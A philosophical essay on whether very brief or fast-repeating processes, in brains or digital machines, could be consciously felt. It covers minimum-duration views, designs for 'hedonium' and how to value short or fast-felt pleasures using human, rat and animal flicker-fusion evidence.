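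Another commenter objected that a computing device can't be frictionless because it has to lose some energy whenever it settles into a new state. Pruss replied that the friction only needs to be low enough for one turn to move everything. But a push takes time to travel through a real gear, and it can't travel faster than light. Real gears would therefore turn one after another, however quickly, so the case tests only what computational theories imply in principle.

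Pruss worries that the order of causes among the gears might amount to a kind of internal time, as real as the time outside. He offers a case that counts against this. Alice is a conscious computer whose operator backs up her memory after day 4. She thinks about the foundations of mathematics on day 5 and group theory on day 6. The operator then restores the backup, and on day 7 she thinks about foundations again. Nothing she thought on day 6 causes her thoughts on day 7. But if she found day 5 unpleasant, it would make sense on the evening of day 6 for her to dread the restoration, because the unpleasantness would come next. The order of her experiences therefore seems to depend on something besides the causal links in her computation.

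A functionalist doesn't have to accept that the gears live a life. Campero and colleagues compare a computer running an algorithm with the same algorithm written out on a wall. Both preserve the order of the steps, but they seem to be different processes, partly because only the computer's states follow one another in time. The gears are like the wall because all their results are present at once. A functionalist could therefore require the steps to happen one after another but let each be arbitrarily short. This would rule out the gears without setting a minimum in physical time.

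### Pauses and slow clocks

Slowing a computation down causes different problems, some of which already arise in ordinary hardware. Shiller (2025), in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, notes that the clusters of chips that run chatbots often interweave the calculations for many responses. Suppose one of these computations would be conscious if it ran alone. Shiller thinks there are two coherent views of what happens when it is interwoven with others, either that many minds share the cluster or that there is at most one. He doesn't see how to decide between them.

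In an earlier draft, which Campero and colleagues quote, Shiller asks about more extreme interruptions. If someone pauses a computation midway through an experience and restarts it 1,000 years later, does the experience last for 1,000 years, or does the subject feel nothing in between? And if a computer's clock ticks once every 1,000 years and the computer sits motionless between ticks, do its experiences come and go?

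The subject wouldn't notice the pause, because the restarted computation would continue from the exact state in which it stopped. But if being in a certain state is enough for an experience, and the computer's memory preserves that state, she might spend 1,000 years in pain, like Builes's Frozen Twin. If experience instead depends on the transitions between states, she feels nothing until the computer restarts. The steps view fits better with this second account, since it defines a process by its transitions.

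If a pain is spread over 100 steps and the machine is paused after step 50, then whether anyone was in pain before the pause depends on whether someone restarts the machine 1,000 years later. Builes and Impagnatiello objected even to present consciousness depending on the next 100 ms. A believer in a minimum number of steps could avoid this by saying that the pain comes only with the last step and that the other 99 are preparation, but then the pain itself lasts for just one step.

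People who prefer clock time face a problem of their own, because there are several ways to make a process last longer. Take one with 100 steps, each of which takes 1 ms to happen:

| What someone does to the process | Time spent changing | Time from start to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 ms | 100 ms |
| Adds one pause of 1,000 years | 100 ms | 1,000 years |
| Adds a wait of 10 seconds after each step | 100 ms | About 17 minutes |
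| Makes each step take 10 seconds to happen | About 17 minutes | About 17 minutes |

A minimum in clock time could apply to either column. If it applies to the time from start to finish, time when the machine is off can help to produce an experience. A process that normally takes a microsecond would reach 100 ms if someone switched the machine off halfway through and on again a tenth of a second later. It is very hard to believe that this pause could turn an unfelt process into a felt one.

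If the minimum applies to the time spent changing, whether speeding up a computer could push a process below it depends on the method. A chip whose signals moved faster would spend less time changing, so it could push a process below the minimum. Raising a processor's clock speed couldn't, because it only shortens the wait between one round of signals and the next.

With Shiller's clock, which ticks once a millennium, the processor would also spend the same total time changing state. Yet someone who counts the minimum in physical time may not want to add up brief bursts of activity that are centuries apart, and may insist that the process run without a break. An ordinary processor might not qualify then either, since it also waits between ticks.

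There is no sharp line between a pause and a slow step. *Causal Event Networks* (2014) imagines a brain-like machine that runs normally, slows almost to a standstill and then runs normally again. If we gradually speed up the slow stretch until the machine runs normally throughout, there is no obvious point at which two separate periods of consciousness would become one. The paper holds that speeding up a conscious process leaves it conscious, but also that consciousness needs a certain density of computation in space and time. This requirement would rule out the millennium-long clock, but it would set a maximum time for a given number of steps rather than a minimum.

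### Why a living brain might need real time

Seth thinks digital computers are the wrong place to look for consciousness, partly because algorithms leave out the continuity in time that life, brain activity and experience share. A living thing has to resist decay at every moment, and it can't stop for 1,000 years and then carry on. Brain activity depends on continuous processes. Seth adds that experience flows from moment to moment and doesn't jump from one state to another.

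Seth is right that brains differ from algorithms in this way, but algorithms are abstractions that run on physical computers. Seth himself notes that a computer needs energy to keep its ones and zeros from changing. David Reichert, quoted in the blog post, also says that pointing out that biology is different isn't enough, because we need to know why the difference should matter for consciousness.

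The flow of experience might be such a reason, but the evidence for discrete windows makes it uncertain whether experience is continuous. Even if it is, the simulated woman with the toothache would also describe her experience as flowing. So a believer in conscious simulations will want a reason to think she is wrong and we are right.

It is also unclear how Seth's argument could lead to a minimum duration. A continuous process can be as short as you like. A cell has to keep repairing itself to stay alive, but it only has to repair damage at least as fast as the damage occurs. If both happened a thousand times faster, the cell would survive just as well.

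Seth also includes precise timing among the features of brains that a Turing machine doesn't capture. The neuroscientist Dean Buonomano's work on how brains tell time suggests how they might use such timing. Hearing a click changes the strength of some connections between neurons, and the change fades over a few hundred milliseconds. The circuit is therefore in a different state when a second click arrives after 100 ms than when it arrives after 300 ms, so the neurons can respond differently to the two intervals without a separate clock. If we recorded only the order of the clicks, we would lose information that the brain uses.

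This is good evidence that intervals matter to what a brain does, but it doesn't show that a simulation must take the same amount of real time. A program can store the strength of each connection as a number and lower it a little at every step, so that the value is right when the second click arrives, however fast the program runs. In reply to Seth, the blog post argues more generally that a function can be non-computational without depending on living material. For example, an engineer could build electronic parts whose responses fade at the same rate as a neuron's.

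### When being on time is part of the task

In *Computing in the nick of time*, Ritchie and Klein challenge the idea that computation itself is timeless. Their main example is the version of *Pac-Man* for the Atari 2600, a games console. Pac-Man eats round dots in the original arcade game but rectangles in the Atari version, and Ritchie and Klein argue that nobody can explain this difference without mentioning how long things take.

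The Atari had no separate memory for a picture of the screen, so its processor had to supply the picture while the television was drawing it. The television's beam drew one line every 63.6 microseconds, whether or not the processor was ready. The graphics chip normally made the right half of the maze a mirror image of the left, but the halves began to differ as Pac-Man ate the dots. The program then had to set up the left half of each line before the beam arrived and change the settings just before the beam crossed the middle. The processor was too slow to do this and also draw round dots.

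Programmers call this real-time computing and distinguish several kinds of deadline. Missing a hard deadline counts as a failure of the whole system. After a firm deadline the result is useless, but the system can survive an occasional miss. After a soft deadline the result gradually loses value. Speed alone isn't enough, because the picture would be just as wrong if the Atari changed its settings too early as if it changed them too late.

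One objection to counting timing as part of a computation is that anything might then count, including the machine's price. Ritchie and Klein reply that an ugly and expensive adding machine still adds correctly, whereas an automatic landing system hasn't done its job if the correct answer arrives after the plane has hit the ground. Another objection is that we could describe the task as computing both a result and the moment to deliver it, and that this description would itself be timeless. They answer that knowing when a result is due doesn't explain how a machine reliably delivers it on time.

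The paper suggests that the brain may also be a real-time system, which seems likely, since someone who reaches for a falling glass has a hard deadline. But the paper is about computation and explanation, and it leaves open whether timing matters for consciousness. A person who reaches too late fails to catch the glass but is still conscious of it breaking.

The Atari's deadlines also came from the television, which drew each line in 63.6 microseconds. If the television had drawn each line in half the time, a console running twice as fast could have kept up in the same way. The line time mattered only because the program had to stay in time with the beam.

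### Keeping everything in proportion

This suggests a view between counting steps and measuring clock time, on which only the ratios between durations matter. Speeding up a conscious process would not affect the experience if all its parts, and any inputs it has to keep pace with, sped up by the same factor.

In a simplified version of Buonomano's circuit, the effect of a click fades exponentially with a time constant of, say, 200 ms. The fraction left when the next click arrives is *e*^(−gap / time constant), which depends only on the ratio of the gap to the time constant.

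| What runs twice as fast | Gap between clicks | Time constant | Effect left at the second click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 ms | 200 ms | 61% |
| The clicks | 50 ms | 200 ms | 78% |
| The brain | 100 ms | 100 ms | 37% |
| Both | 50 ms | 100 ms | 61% |

If only the clicks or only the brain speeds up, the circuit responds as it would to a different interval, but if both speed up, it responds exactly as before.

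Suppose everything in a sealed room happens a thousand times faster than usual, including the processes in the brain and body of the woman who lives there. She stubs her toe, and a jab of pain that would normally last 200 ms lasts 0.2 ms by clocks outside. She shouts, and the sound reaches her ears a thousand times sooner than usual. By the clocks in the room, the pain lasts 200 ms. If experiences need 100 ms of physical time, she feels nothing. The ratio view and the steps view both imply that she is in pain, which seems much more plausible, because the jab is unusually brief only relative to things outside the room, and those have no effect on her.

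A defender of clock time can object that the case is physically impossible. The fastest human nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres a second, so speeding a brain up more than three million times would require signals that travel faster than light, unless the brain also shrank. Even much smaller increases would be impossible for living tissue, because chemical reactions in the body can't run a thousand times faster. The woman in the room would have to be made of something other than ordinary flesh, and perhaps that is why she would feel nothing.

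Consciousness may depend on particular chemistry, but then a minimum duration would exist only because the necessary chemicals can't react any faster. To defend a minimum that depends on physical time itself, someone would have to explain why 0.2 ms is too short even when every other condition for consciousness is met. None of the arguments from living processes or real-time computing explains this.

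The ratio view's claim about inputs also needs qualifying, because keeping pace with the world probably matters more for what someone experiences than for whether they experience anything. If the woman's brain ran ten times faster while the room stayed at normal speed, speech would sound slow and deep to her, and a thrown ball would seem to drift through the air. The contents of her experiences would change, but there is no reason to think the experiences would stop.

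The ratio view can be applied to digital minds in two ways, because a simulation contains simulated durations, such as the 200 ms over which the effect of a click fades, and the hardware takes physical time to calculate them. If only the ratios between simulated durations matter, pauses and irregular delays in the hardware cannot change them, and the ratio view has the same implications as the steps view. If the ratios between physical events matter, a very slow but regular clock would leave an experience intact, but a pause of 1,000 years in the middle could destroy it. Uneven gaps in processing on a chip that many conversations share could also destroy it.

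Integrated information theory is closer to the physical version, since it is applied to updates in the hardware, though it doesn't fix how long they last. A computational functionalist has little reason to adopt the physical version. The program's next state would be the same after a regular or an irregular delay, so the ratios between physical durations make no difference to the computation.

Even a strict timing requirement might be fairly easy for a machine to meet. Campero and colleagues sort challenges to digital consciousness by how much they rule out, and they put physical time in the mildest group, which leaves digital consciousness possible. Programmers of the Atari, a digital computer, met deadlines measured in microseconds. If regular timing mattered, an engineer could give each mind its own chip and a steady clock. A requirement for 100 ms of continuous physical change would be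 harder to meet, because the hardware would have to change slowly and without a break, and adding delays to a fast processor wouldn't achieve that.

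## Whether very short, fast-repeating pleasure states would be felt

A designer of hedonium would have to start from the pleasures of people and other animals, the only ones known. Researchers know much more about how quickly people decide that they like something than about how quickly the pleasure itself arises, and no study has measured the shortest pleasure anyone can feel.

### How quickly people like what they hear and see

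In *Rapid Timing of Musical Aesthetic Judgments*, Belfi, Kasdan and colleagues (2018) played people excerpts of classical, jazz and electronic music lasting between 250 ms and 10 seconds, and asked them to rate how much they liked each one on a nine-point scale. People judged electronic pieces accurately within 500 ms, and classical and jazz pieces within 750 ms. When they rated 60-second excerpts continuously, their ratings of the most-liked and least-liked pieces differed within three seconds.

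An accurate judgement in this sense isn't the same as feeling pleasure. A listener's rating of half a second of music could predict how much they will like a longer excerpt because they recognised a style they usually enjoy. Belfi and colleagues describe these quick ratings as gut-level decisions.

People can judge pictures from even shorter exposures. Verhavert, Wagemans and Augustin (2018), in *Beauty in the blink of an eye*, showed people 54 paintings for between 10 and 500 ms and found that their judgements were consistent even after very brief glances. People needed longer exposures to judge how impressive a painting was than to judge its beauty. But a 10 ms exposure doesn't show that 10 ms of processing is enough, for the same reason that a visible 1 ms flash doesn't show that 1 ms is enough.

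*Dynamic neural representations of scene beauty are relatively unaffected by stimulus timing* reports brain recordings in which electrical activity related to a scene's beauty began within 150 to 200 ms of the scene's appearance. The activity persisted, and showing the scene for 100 ms instead of 1,450 ms made no significant difference to it. The brain evidently registers something about beauty early and continues to do so after a briefly shown scene has gone, but the recordings don't show when the viewer starts to enjoy it.

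*Beauty at a glance* (Brielmann, Vale and Pelli, 2017) is the most direct attempt to follow pleasure over time. Its 21 participants looked at pictures or sucked a sweet for 1, 6, 15 or 30 seconds. The pictures included some that participants had chosen as "movingly beautiful" and some of IKEA furniture. During each trial and for about a minute or more afterwards, participants spread two fingers on a touchscreen to show how much pleasure they felt, spreading them wider for greater pleasure.

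The ratings followed the same pattern however long the picture or sweet lasted. They rose towards a plateau with a time constant of about 2.5 seconds, so they were about a third of the way there after one second and two-thirds of the way after 2.5 seconds. They then faded with a time constant of about 70 seconds. The height of the plateau did not depend on how long the picture or sweet lasted. In the one-second trials, the ratings peaked after the picture or sweet had gone.

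Pleasure may take less than 2.5 seconds to arise, because that figure includes the time people needed to notice how they felt, turn it into a rating and move their fingers. The touchscreen also recorded their answers only once a second. When volunteers used the same method to follow random numbers that changed every three seconds, they were typically off by 1.5 points on a scale from 1 to 10. The method would not detect a pleasure that came and went within 100 ms.

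Brielmann and colleagues review studies of exposures shorter than a second, and the results conflict. In some, people liked pictures slightly more the longer they saw them, by about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale for every extra 100 ms. In another, liking did not increase overall between 100 and 500 ms. One team recorded the activity of the muscle that pulls the mouth into a smile, which doesn't require a rating. The muscle was more active when abstract patterns appeared for 400 ms rather than 47 ms, but exposure time made no difference for faces.

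Even perfect ratings might not show when the pleasure begins. *Toward a Neural Chronometry for the Aesthetic Experience of Music* distinguishes an early emotional reaction, "core liking", from conscious liking, which includes a decision about the music and most likely comes later. If that is right, the rating experiments measure how long people need to judge the music, and the pleasure could begin well before that judgment or only after it.

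### What rats will work for

Animal experiments allow much better control of timing, because researchers can produce a reward directly in the brain. Rats will press levers, run uphill over hurdles and cross electrified grids for electrical pulses to certain brain areas. They will even give up their only daily chance to eat if they have constant access to the pulses. Shizgal explains in *On the neural computation of utility* how the value of these pulses seems to depend on their number and timing.

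Each pulse makes the neurons near the electrode fire once. A later circuit, which Shizgal calls an integrator, adds up their firings. 100 neurons firing ten times each have the same effect as 20 neurons firing 50 times each in the same period, because both give 1,000 firings. If the pulses continue at the same rate, the reward grows for a while and then levels off. It levels off sooner when the neurons fire faster.

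Breton, Mullett and colleagues (2013), in *Validation and extension of the reward-mountain model*, compared trains of pulses lasting 0.25 seconds with trains lasting one second. Six rats earned each train by holding down a lever, and the team varied the pulse frequency and how long the rats had to hold the lever. In all six rats, the longer trains produced half of the maximum reward at a lower pulse frequency, so a higher frequency can make up for a shorter train.

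In three of the rats, a higher frequency seemed to make up completely for the shorter duration. The other three worked longer for the strongest one-second trains than for the strongest quarter-second ones, so duration apparently added something that frequency could not replace. Breton and colleagues suggest that the electrodes in these rats stimulated two circuits that add up signals separately.

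Other experiments use light to excite particular neurons. *Optogenetic Mimicry of the Transient Activation of Dopamine Neurons by Natural Reward* reports that a 200 ms pulse of light to dopamine neurons is enough to make animals repeat an action. The researchers chose 200 ms because dopamine neurons fire faster for about that long after a natural reward suddenly appears. In *Phasic excitation of ventral tegmental dopamine neurons potentiates the initiation of conditioned approach behavior*, Ilango, Kesner and colleagues (2014) found that mice quickly learned to press a lever for trains of light pulses to dopamine neurons. In *The Lateral Preoptic Area and Its Projection to the VTA Regulate VTA Activity*, rats worked harder as the researchers lengthened the stimulation from one second, even though each reward required more and more responses as a session went on.

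These results show that a fifth of a second of stimulation can change what an animal does, but not that the stimulation feels good. Shizgal argues that a reward can change behaviour without feeling good. In one study, heroin users worked hard for low doses of morphine that they rated as worth nothing and didn't like at all. They gave salt water the same ratings but didn't work for it. At higher doses of morphine, their ratings matched their behaviour. People given electrical stimulation in areas like those tested in rats have called it pleasurable, but this doesn't establish that every rewarding pulse train is felt.

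The animals also choose based on what they remember, not what they are feeling at the time. Shizgal compares them with colonoscopy patients, whose memory of the procedure reflected its worst moment and its end but not its length, which ranged from 4 to 67 minutes. So a rat that is indifferent between a short train of stimulation and a long one may remember them as equally good, even if the long one felt good for longer.

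A designer can't derive a minimum duration from these results. Researchers chose the 200 ms pulses and quarter-second trains as lengths to test, and the brain activity they cause can continue after they end. Neurons are also limited in how fast they can fire, and a machine might not have that limit. In Breton's model, the rewarded neurons fire at most about 343 times a second, so a single neuron could fire only three times in 10 ms.

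### A pleasure that lasts 300 nanoseconds

Suppose that the process behind one moment of human pleasure takes 300 ms and consists of 100 steps that must happen in sequence. Both figures are illustrative. The number of steps is based on an argument that the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard made in 1982. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond, and people can do complicated things, such as recognise a picture, in a few hundred milliseconds. The brain must therefore complete such tasks in about 100 steps or fewer, although billions of neurons can take part in each step. Feldman and Ballard weren't writing about pleasure, and their argument gives only a rough upper limit on the number of steps.

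Now suppose that a machine carries out the same steps a million times faster.

| | Brain | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 3 ms | 3 nanoseconds |
| The complete process | 300 ms | 300 nanoseconds |
| Processes per second, if resetting takes no time | About 3.3 | About 3.3 million |
| Length compared with a 100 ms minimum | Three times as long | About 330,000 times too short |

This speed is extreme but not physically impossible. Light travels about 90 cm in 3 nanoseconds, so a signal could cross something the size of a brain within one step.

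The exact length of the human process hardly matters. If it took 2.5 seconds, like the rise in Brielmann's ratings, the machine would finish in 2.5 microseconds, still 40,000 times shorter than a 100 ms minimum. In the original example, a designer who had to respect that minimum could speed the process up by a factor of three at most.

### Four ways to build it

A designer could use such a machine in several ways, and people who disagree about the minimum duration of an experience will disagree about which of them would produce any pleasure.

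- The *fast cycle* runs all 100 steps in 300 nanoseconds and then resets.
- The *cut-down cycle* runs only five of the steps, to save resources, and resets after 15 nanoseconds.
- The *held state* runs the 100 steps once and then stays in the state it has reached, without resetting.
- The *long run* packs about 330,000 fast cycles into 100 ms, one straight after another. Even if nobody could feel a single cycle, the whole run might be long enough to feel.

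The next table shows what each view likely implies about whether somebody would feel pleasure. These are inferences from the views, not claims their proponents have made. They assume that a machine can feel pleasure and that the human process is the right one to copy.

| View | Fast cycle | Cut-down cycle | Held state | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity must last at least 100 ms | No | No | Yes, if the activity continues | Only if the whole run counts as one process |
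| Experience arrives in discrete windows | Yes, if the windows speed up too | Only if the network still settles | Yes, at least briefly | Same as the fast cycle, unless something combines the cycles |
| The smallest experience is an extended present | Only if a very brief state can present a longer time | Doubtful | Only if the state presents time as passing | Same as the fast cycle, unless something joins the cycles |
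| There is no minimum | Yes | Yes, if it includes a pleasure state | Yes, for as long as the state lasts | Yes, in every cycle |
| Integrated information theory | Yes, on suitable hardware | Probably not | Yes, on suitable hardware | Yes, in every cycle, on suitable hardware |
| At least 100 steps | Yes | No | Yes, at least once | Yes, in every cycle |

Someone who believes in a 100 ms minimum has the simplest reason to deny that the fast cycle would be felt, since the cycle is far too short. They could accept that the held state would be felt, but only if holding it involves the right kind of activity. Libet thought that neurons had to keep firing, and a memory chip that merely stores a pattern for 100 ms does nothing comparable. Defenders of the minimum would still need to explain why physical time itself matters before they could apply it to a machine.

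On the discrete-window view, the answer depends on what sets the length of a window. In the two-stage model that Herzog and colleagues proposed, a percept occurs when a network settles into a stable pattern. A network that works a million times faster should settle in a millionth of the time. If the machine copied the alpha rhythm, that would speed up too. So even someone who puts human windows at 100 or 400 ms has little reason to expect windows of the same length in the machine. If the settled pattern is itself the experience, the cut-down cycle might be enough, because the designer could put the network straight into that pattern.

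For people who think the smallest experience is an extended present, the content of the pleasure matters more than its duration. Builes and Impagnatiello note that we hear a C flow into a D over milliseconds, not picoseconds. An extensionalist, who thinks that an experience of change lasts as long as the change, will deny that anyone could hear half a second of music within a 300-nanosecond cycle. But if the notes were also part of the machine, they would be a million times shorter too, and the experience could last as long as they do. A retentionalist doesn't need this reply, because they think a brief state can represent a longer time. The held state, by contrast, can last for hours, but if pleasure involves a sense of time passing, something in the state has to present time as passing.

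If there is no minimum, the cut-down cycle could need the fewest resources of the four, because the designer could keep only the part of the process in which the pleasure occurs and drop the steps that lead up to it. Builes's reply to the Frozen Twin raises a difficulty for the held state, which otherwise looks even simpler. If the speed at which things are changing is part of what makes a state painful or pleasant, then freezing the state destroys it. The machine would have to hold a pattern while its parts kept working, as a fountain keeps its shape while water moves through it. It is unknown whether any pleasure has such a pattern.

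On integrated information theory, whether each design would be felt depends on the time grain. If the human grain is 30 ms, an exact causal copy that updates a million times faster has a grain of 30 nanoseconds. A fast cycle would then last ten grains, but a cut-down cycle would last only half of one. Campero and colleagues point out that even inactive parts count towards a system's causal structure on this theory, so a circuit in the held state could be conscious while doing almost nothing. None of the designs would produce experience on a conventional computer, according to the theory.

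A minimum of 100 steps rules out only the cut-down cycle. However, the right minimum depends heavily on which steps belong to the pleasure. When someone enjoys a piece of chocolate, much of the process may go into identifying the taste. If 95 of the 100 steps are such preparation, a minimum of 100 is far too high, and five steps might be enough. Using a step count to limit hedonium would require a theory of which steps make the process a pleasure.

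*A Theory of Consciousness from a Theoretical Computer Science Perspective* defines conscious awareness in its model, the Conscious Turing Machine, as the moment when the machine's many processors receive a broadcast. A single broadcast of a pleasant message would meet that definition, but it would lack the continual cycles of prediction, feedback and learning to which the paper partly attributes the machine's *feeling* of consciousness. One broadcast might therefore not be enough for hedonium. Even the fast cycle might lack learning, because a complete reset erases whatever the machine has learned.

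### Replaying a pleasure

If every cycle starts in the same state and receives the same input, a deterministic machine will go through the same states each time. The designer could therefore also save resources by recording one cycle and playing it back. The playback could last as long as the original and contain as many states in the same order, so neither a minimum clock time nor a minimum number of states would rule out its being felt.

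A computational functionalist can reject the playback for a different reason, which is that it computes nothing. Campero and colleagues discuss an example from the philosopher Colin Klein, in which a videotape of someone's life goes through the same sequence of states as the life without carrying out any computation. A device that produces 9 when someone enters 3 and 3 is multiplying only if it would have produced 10 for 2 and 5. Similarly, a machine that computes a pleasure would have gone through different states if its starting conditions had been different, but a recording would not.

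Suppose two machines go through exactly the same activity in every cycle, but only one has extra parts that would respond if its input changed. The input never changes, so the extra parts never do anything. A functionalist who accepts the reply to the videotape seems to have to say that one machine feels pleasure and the other doesn't, because of parts that stay idle. Many people think that what someone feels depends on what actually happens in the brain. In support, Klein notes that anaesthetics presumably work by blocking activity that would otherwise have occurred, and wouldn't affect neurons that were going to stay silent anyway.

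The functionalist could hold that idle parts matter, as proponents of integrated information theory also do. Hedonium would then need hardware for events that never occur, which limits how simple it can be but not how short its cycles can be. Or the functionalist could require only that each state cause the next. A recording fails this test if the playback device reads each state from storage, because the states then don't cause one another. This requirement seems more plausible, and it explains why a step has to be more than just an item in a sequence. It is less clear whether it captures what functionalists mean by computation.

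### Whether cycles could be felt together

Even if nobody could feel a 300-nanosecond cycle on its own, perhaps people who believe in a minimum duration could still accept that a long run of cycles would be felt. A lamp that flickers more than about 60 times a second usually looks steady, although each flash is very short and the lamp is dark in between. Hundreds of thousands of short cycles might likewise blend into one steady pleasure.

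The lamp looks steady because the viewer's visual response to one flash has not yet faded when the next flash arrives, so the responses overlap. A fast enough light sensor would register every flash separately, which shows that the blending happens in the viewer.

Rewarding brain stimulation works in a similar way. A single pulse makes each neuron fire once, for about a millisecond, but the integrator in Shizgal's account adds up the firings over a much longer time. Many brief, nearly identical events can therefore produce one reward if a slower circuit combines them.

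The fast cycle resets completely after 300 nanoseconds, and the machine has no slower circuit in which anything lasts longer. A meter could give a steady reading of the machine's average power over 100 ms, but the reading would be steady because of the meter's averaging and would not show that anybody in the machine felt a steady pleasure.

The designer could add a slow component that sums the cycles. If this component had the right structure and stayed active for at least 100 ms, someone who believes in a 100 ms minimum could accept that it feels pleasure. But the pleasure would belong to the slow component, and the fast cycles would only be its input, like the pulses from the electrode. A steady electric current might drive the slow component just as well with less energy. The designer would have gained nothing by speeding up the original process, because the slow component could have at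 most ten separate pleasures a second.

One might object that a tenth of a second of brain activity also consists of many short events, since a neuron returns to roughly its resting voltage within a few milliseconds of firing. If those events can add up to one process, perhaps the cycles can too.

Neurons differ in that their firing affects what the brain does next. When a neuron fires, it changes the voltage of other cells and the strength of connections between them, and some of these changes last for hundreds of milliseconds. Removing one burst of firing would usually change the activity that follows, whereas removing one cycle from the middle of the long run would leave the next cycle exactly the same, because the reset erases everything the previous cycle did. The long run is therefore about 330,000 causally separate processes on the same hardware.

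A reset could also be incomplete. If each cycle left a faint trace that took 100 ms to fade, later cycles would depend on earlier ones, and the run would look more like one process. The traces would be the slow process that the original machine lacked. This suggests that the run can count as one process only to the extent that its cycles aren't identical and fully separate.

The view that 100 ms of unbroken activity is enough for a feeling, whether or not the parts affect one another, faces two problems. If a machine alternated between cycles of pleasure and pain, there is no reason why the run should feel neutral, bittersweet, or like anything else in particular, because nothing in the machine combines the two. Red and green flashes can blend into yellow only because the visual system combines the signals they cause. It would also be strange if the same cycles produced no feeling when two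 machines took turns running them, since activity on one machine would fill each pause on the other and no cycle would be affected.

The puzzle about the future arises here too, because the first cycle of a long run is exactly like a cycle that runs once and stops. If only the long run produces an experience, and that experience fills the whole 100 ms, then whether anyone feels anything during the first 300 nanoseconds depends on whether the machine completes another 330,000 cycles. Builes and Impagnatiello would reject this dependence on the future. Someone who believes in a minimum duration could instead say that the pleasure begins only at the end of the run, but then the earlier cycles would have to influence what happens at the end, and the resets prevent that.

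The comparison with flicker therefore does little to support the view that an experience must last at least 100 ms but that 300-nanosecond cycles could still produce pleasure. People who think a single fast cycle is enough for pleasure don't need the comparison. Even on their view, every cycle starts from the same state and keeps no memory of the one before, so each would feel the same and nobody would feel the repetition.

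## How much a very short pleasure would be worth

Even if somebody feels every 300-nanosecond cycle, the pleasure could be worth almost nothing. A minimum duration determines only whether a process produces an experience. How much the experience adds to someone's welfare also depends on its intensity and duration. The machine's cycle might be worth as much as the 300 ms of human pleasure it copies, because it goes through the same steps, or only a millionth as much, because it ends a million times sooner.

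People on different sides of this question measure length differently. Some use objective duration, and others use felt duration, which is an experience's length as the subject experiences it. Felt duration differs from a belief about how much time has passed. Mogensen cites experiments with sounds of up to half a minute, in which people's reports of how fast time felt were unrelated to their estimates of how long the sound lasted.

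### The case for felt duration

Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that digital minds could get far more well-being than humans from the same resources, partly because they might think thousands or even millions of times faster. If a digital mind experienced thousands of years of life in one calendar year, Shulman and Bostrom think we should measure its well-being by those thousands of years.

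Mogensen describes a thought experiment that leads many people to the same view. Tiny probes record everything that happens in Simone's brain from birth to death. After she dies, people use the recordings to simulate her whole life several times. One run takes less than an hour and another takes decades. If simulations can be conscious, each copy has the same joys and toothaches in the same order, and none of them can tell how fast her computer is running. Every run seems equally good for the copy living it, at least as far as her experiences go. If so, how good those experiences are can't depend on how much clock time they take.

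In an example from Lee that doesn't involve computers, you have to choose between two hour-long sessions of equally intense pain. Just before one of them, someone will double the speed of all the processing in your brain, so that the hour will feel like two. Most people would choose the session without the speedup. Vacchablogga's *Experiencing time, and pain* (2020) derives this preference from the general principle that two experiences have the same value if they feel exactly the same.

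On the felt measure, though, an hour of fun that flew by would be worth less than an equally intense one that dragged. People report that time passes quickly when they feel good and slowly when they are in pain. Mogensen notes that this difference might explain why some philosophers think suffering outweighs equally intense happiness of the same length.

### Animals that see faster than people

If felt duration matters, it may already affect how we should treat animals. Researchers often measure the speed of an animal's vision by its *critical flicker fusion frequency*, the rate at which a flickering light starts to look steady. Boström, Dimitrova and colleagues (2016), in *Ultra-Rapid Vision in Birds*, trained wild flycatchers to choose between a steady lamp and a flickering one for a reward of mealworms. They raised the flicker rate until the birds could no longer tell the lamps apart.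 The best pied flycatcher could tell them apart at up to 146 flickers a second (146 Hz).

| Animal | Flicker rate that looks steady |
|---|---|
| A land snail | 0.57 Hz |
| European eel | 14 Hz |
| Human | About 60 Hz |
| Domestic chicken | 87 Hz |
| Pied flycatcher | Up to 146 Hz |
| The beetle *Melanophila acuminata* | 300 to 500 Hz |

The snail and the beetle are the extremes among the 156 species reviewed in *A flashing light may not be that flashy* (Lafitte, Sordello and colleagues, 2022). A more recent study of 237 species found that animals with fast-moving lives tend to have faster vision, according to Trinity College Dublin's *Some animals "see the world" more quickly than others* (2026).

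Jason Schukraft, in a 2020 report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, used flicker fusion as one of 13 possible signs of how fast an animal experiences time. He put the chance that this rate differs between species in morally relevant ways at about 70%. He estimated that songbirds and honeybees have two to ten times as many subjective moments per second as humans, and that the rate varies by no more than a factor of a hundred across the animal kingdom. On his view, the rate of experience multiplies the value of every pleasure and pain. If flicker fusion tracked that rate exactly, a minute of pain for the fastest flycatcher would count as much as about 2.4 minutes for a human.

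Critical flicker-fusion frequency almost certainly doesn't track the subjective experience of time exactly. Of the 200 measurements that Lafitte and colleagues collected, 153 came from recordings of electrical activity, usually in the retina, and a retina can respond to flicker that the animal doesn't see. Even for humans, published figures run from about 10 to 90 Hz. *Critical flicker fusion frequency* attributes this spread mainly to differences in equipment and method. Schukraft also warns that the measure is unfair to animals that live in the dark or rely on other senses, and that much fast processing may be unconscious.

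Some evidence also suggests that how finely we perceive events in time is distinct from how long they feel. Lee points out that hearing separates events much more finely than sight, but time doesn't seem to pass more slowly when we listen. In one experiment, people fell from a raised platform while watching a display that alternated slightly too fast to read. They judged afterwards that their fall had lasted a long time, but they couldn't read the display any better than usual.

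### What felt duration might be

Mogensen thinks we find felt duration important partly because we have only a vague idea of what it is. He considers two accounts of it he finds plausible and argues that neither explains why it should affect how good or bad an experience is.

According to the *cognitivist* account, we judge the speed of events against the speed of our own thoughts. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour said that the car seemed to take five minutes to stop, though it took only a few seconds. Phillips and another philosopher, Valtteri Arstila, attribute such reports to a burst of rapid thinking, which makes the outside world seem slow. Mogensen replies that racing thoughts alone don't make a pain worse. They might make you pay more attention to the pain, but then it is worse because it is more intense.

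Someone might object that a description of pain in terms of neurons would leave us equally unmoved, even though pain matters. Mogensen answers that the cognitivist account describes felt duration in terms of conscious experience, so it shouldn't obscure anything that matters about how the pain feels. This seems right if the account is complete. In any case, the account would be of little use to a designer of hedonium, because a machine that felt only pleasure, with no thoughts and no perception of the outside world, would have nothing to compare.

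The *quantum* account suits fast machines better. It assumes that experience comes in discrete frames, as the evidence for discrete windows might suggest. The philosopher Carla Merino-Rajme holds that we experience whatever fills one frame as lasting one unit of subjective time. A mind with twice as many frames per second would then feel each second as twice as long. This may seem to imply that pain comes in units of one frame, and that more frames mean more pain.

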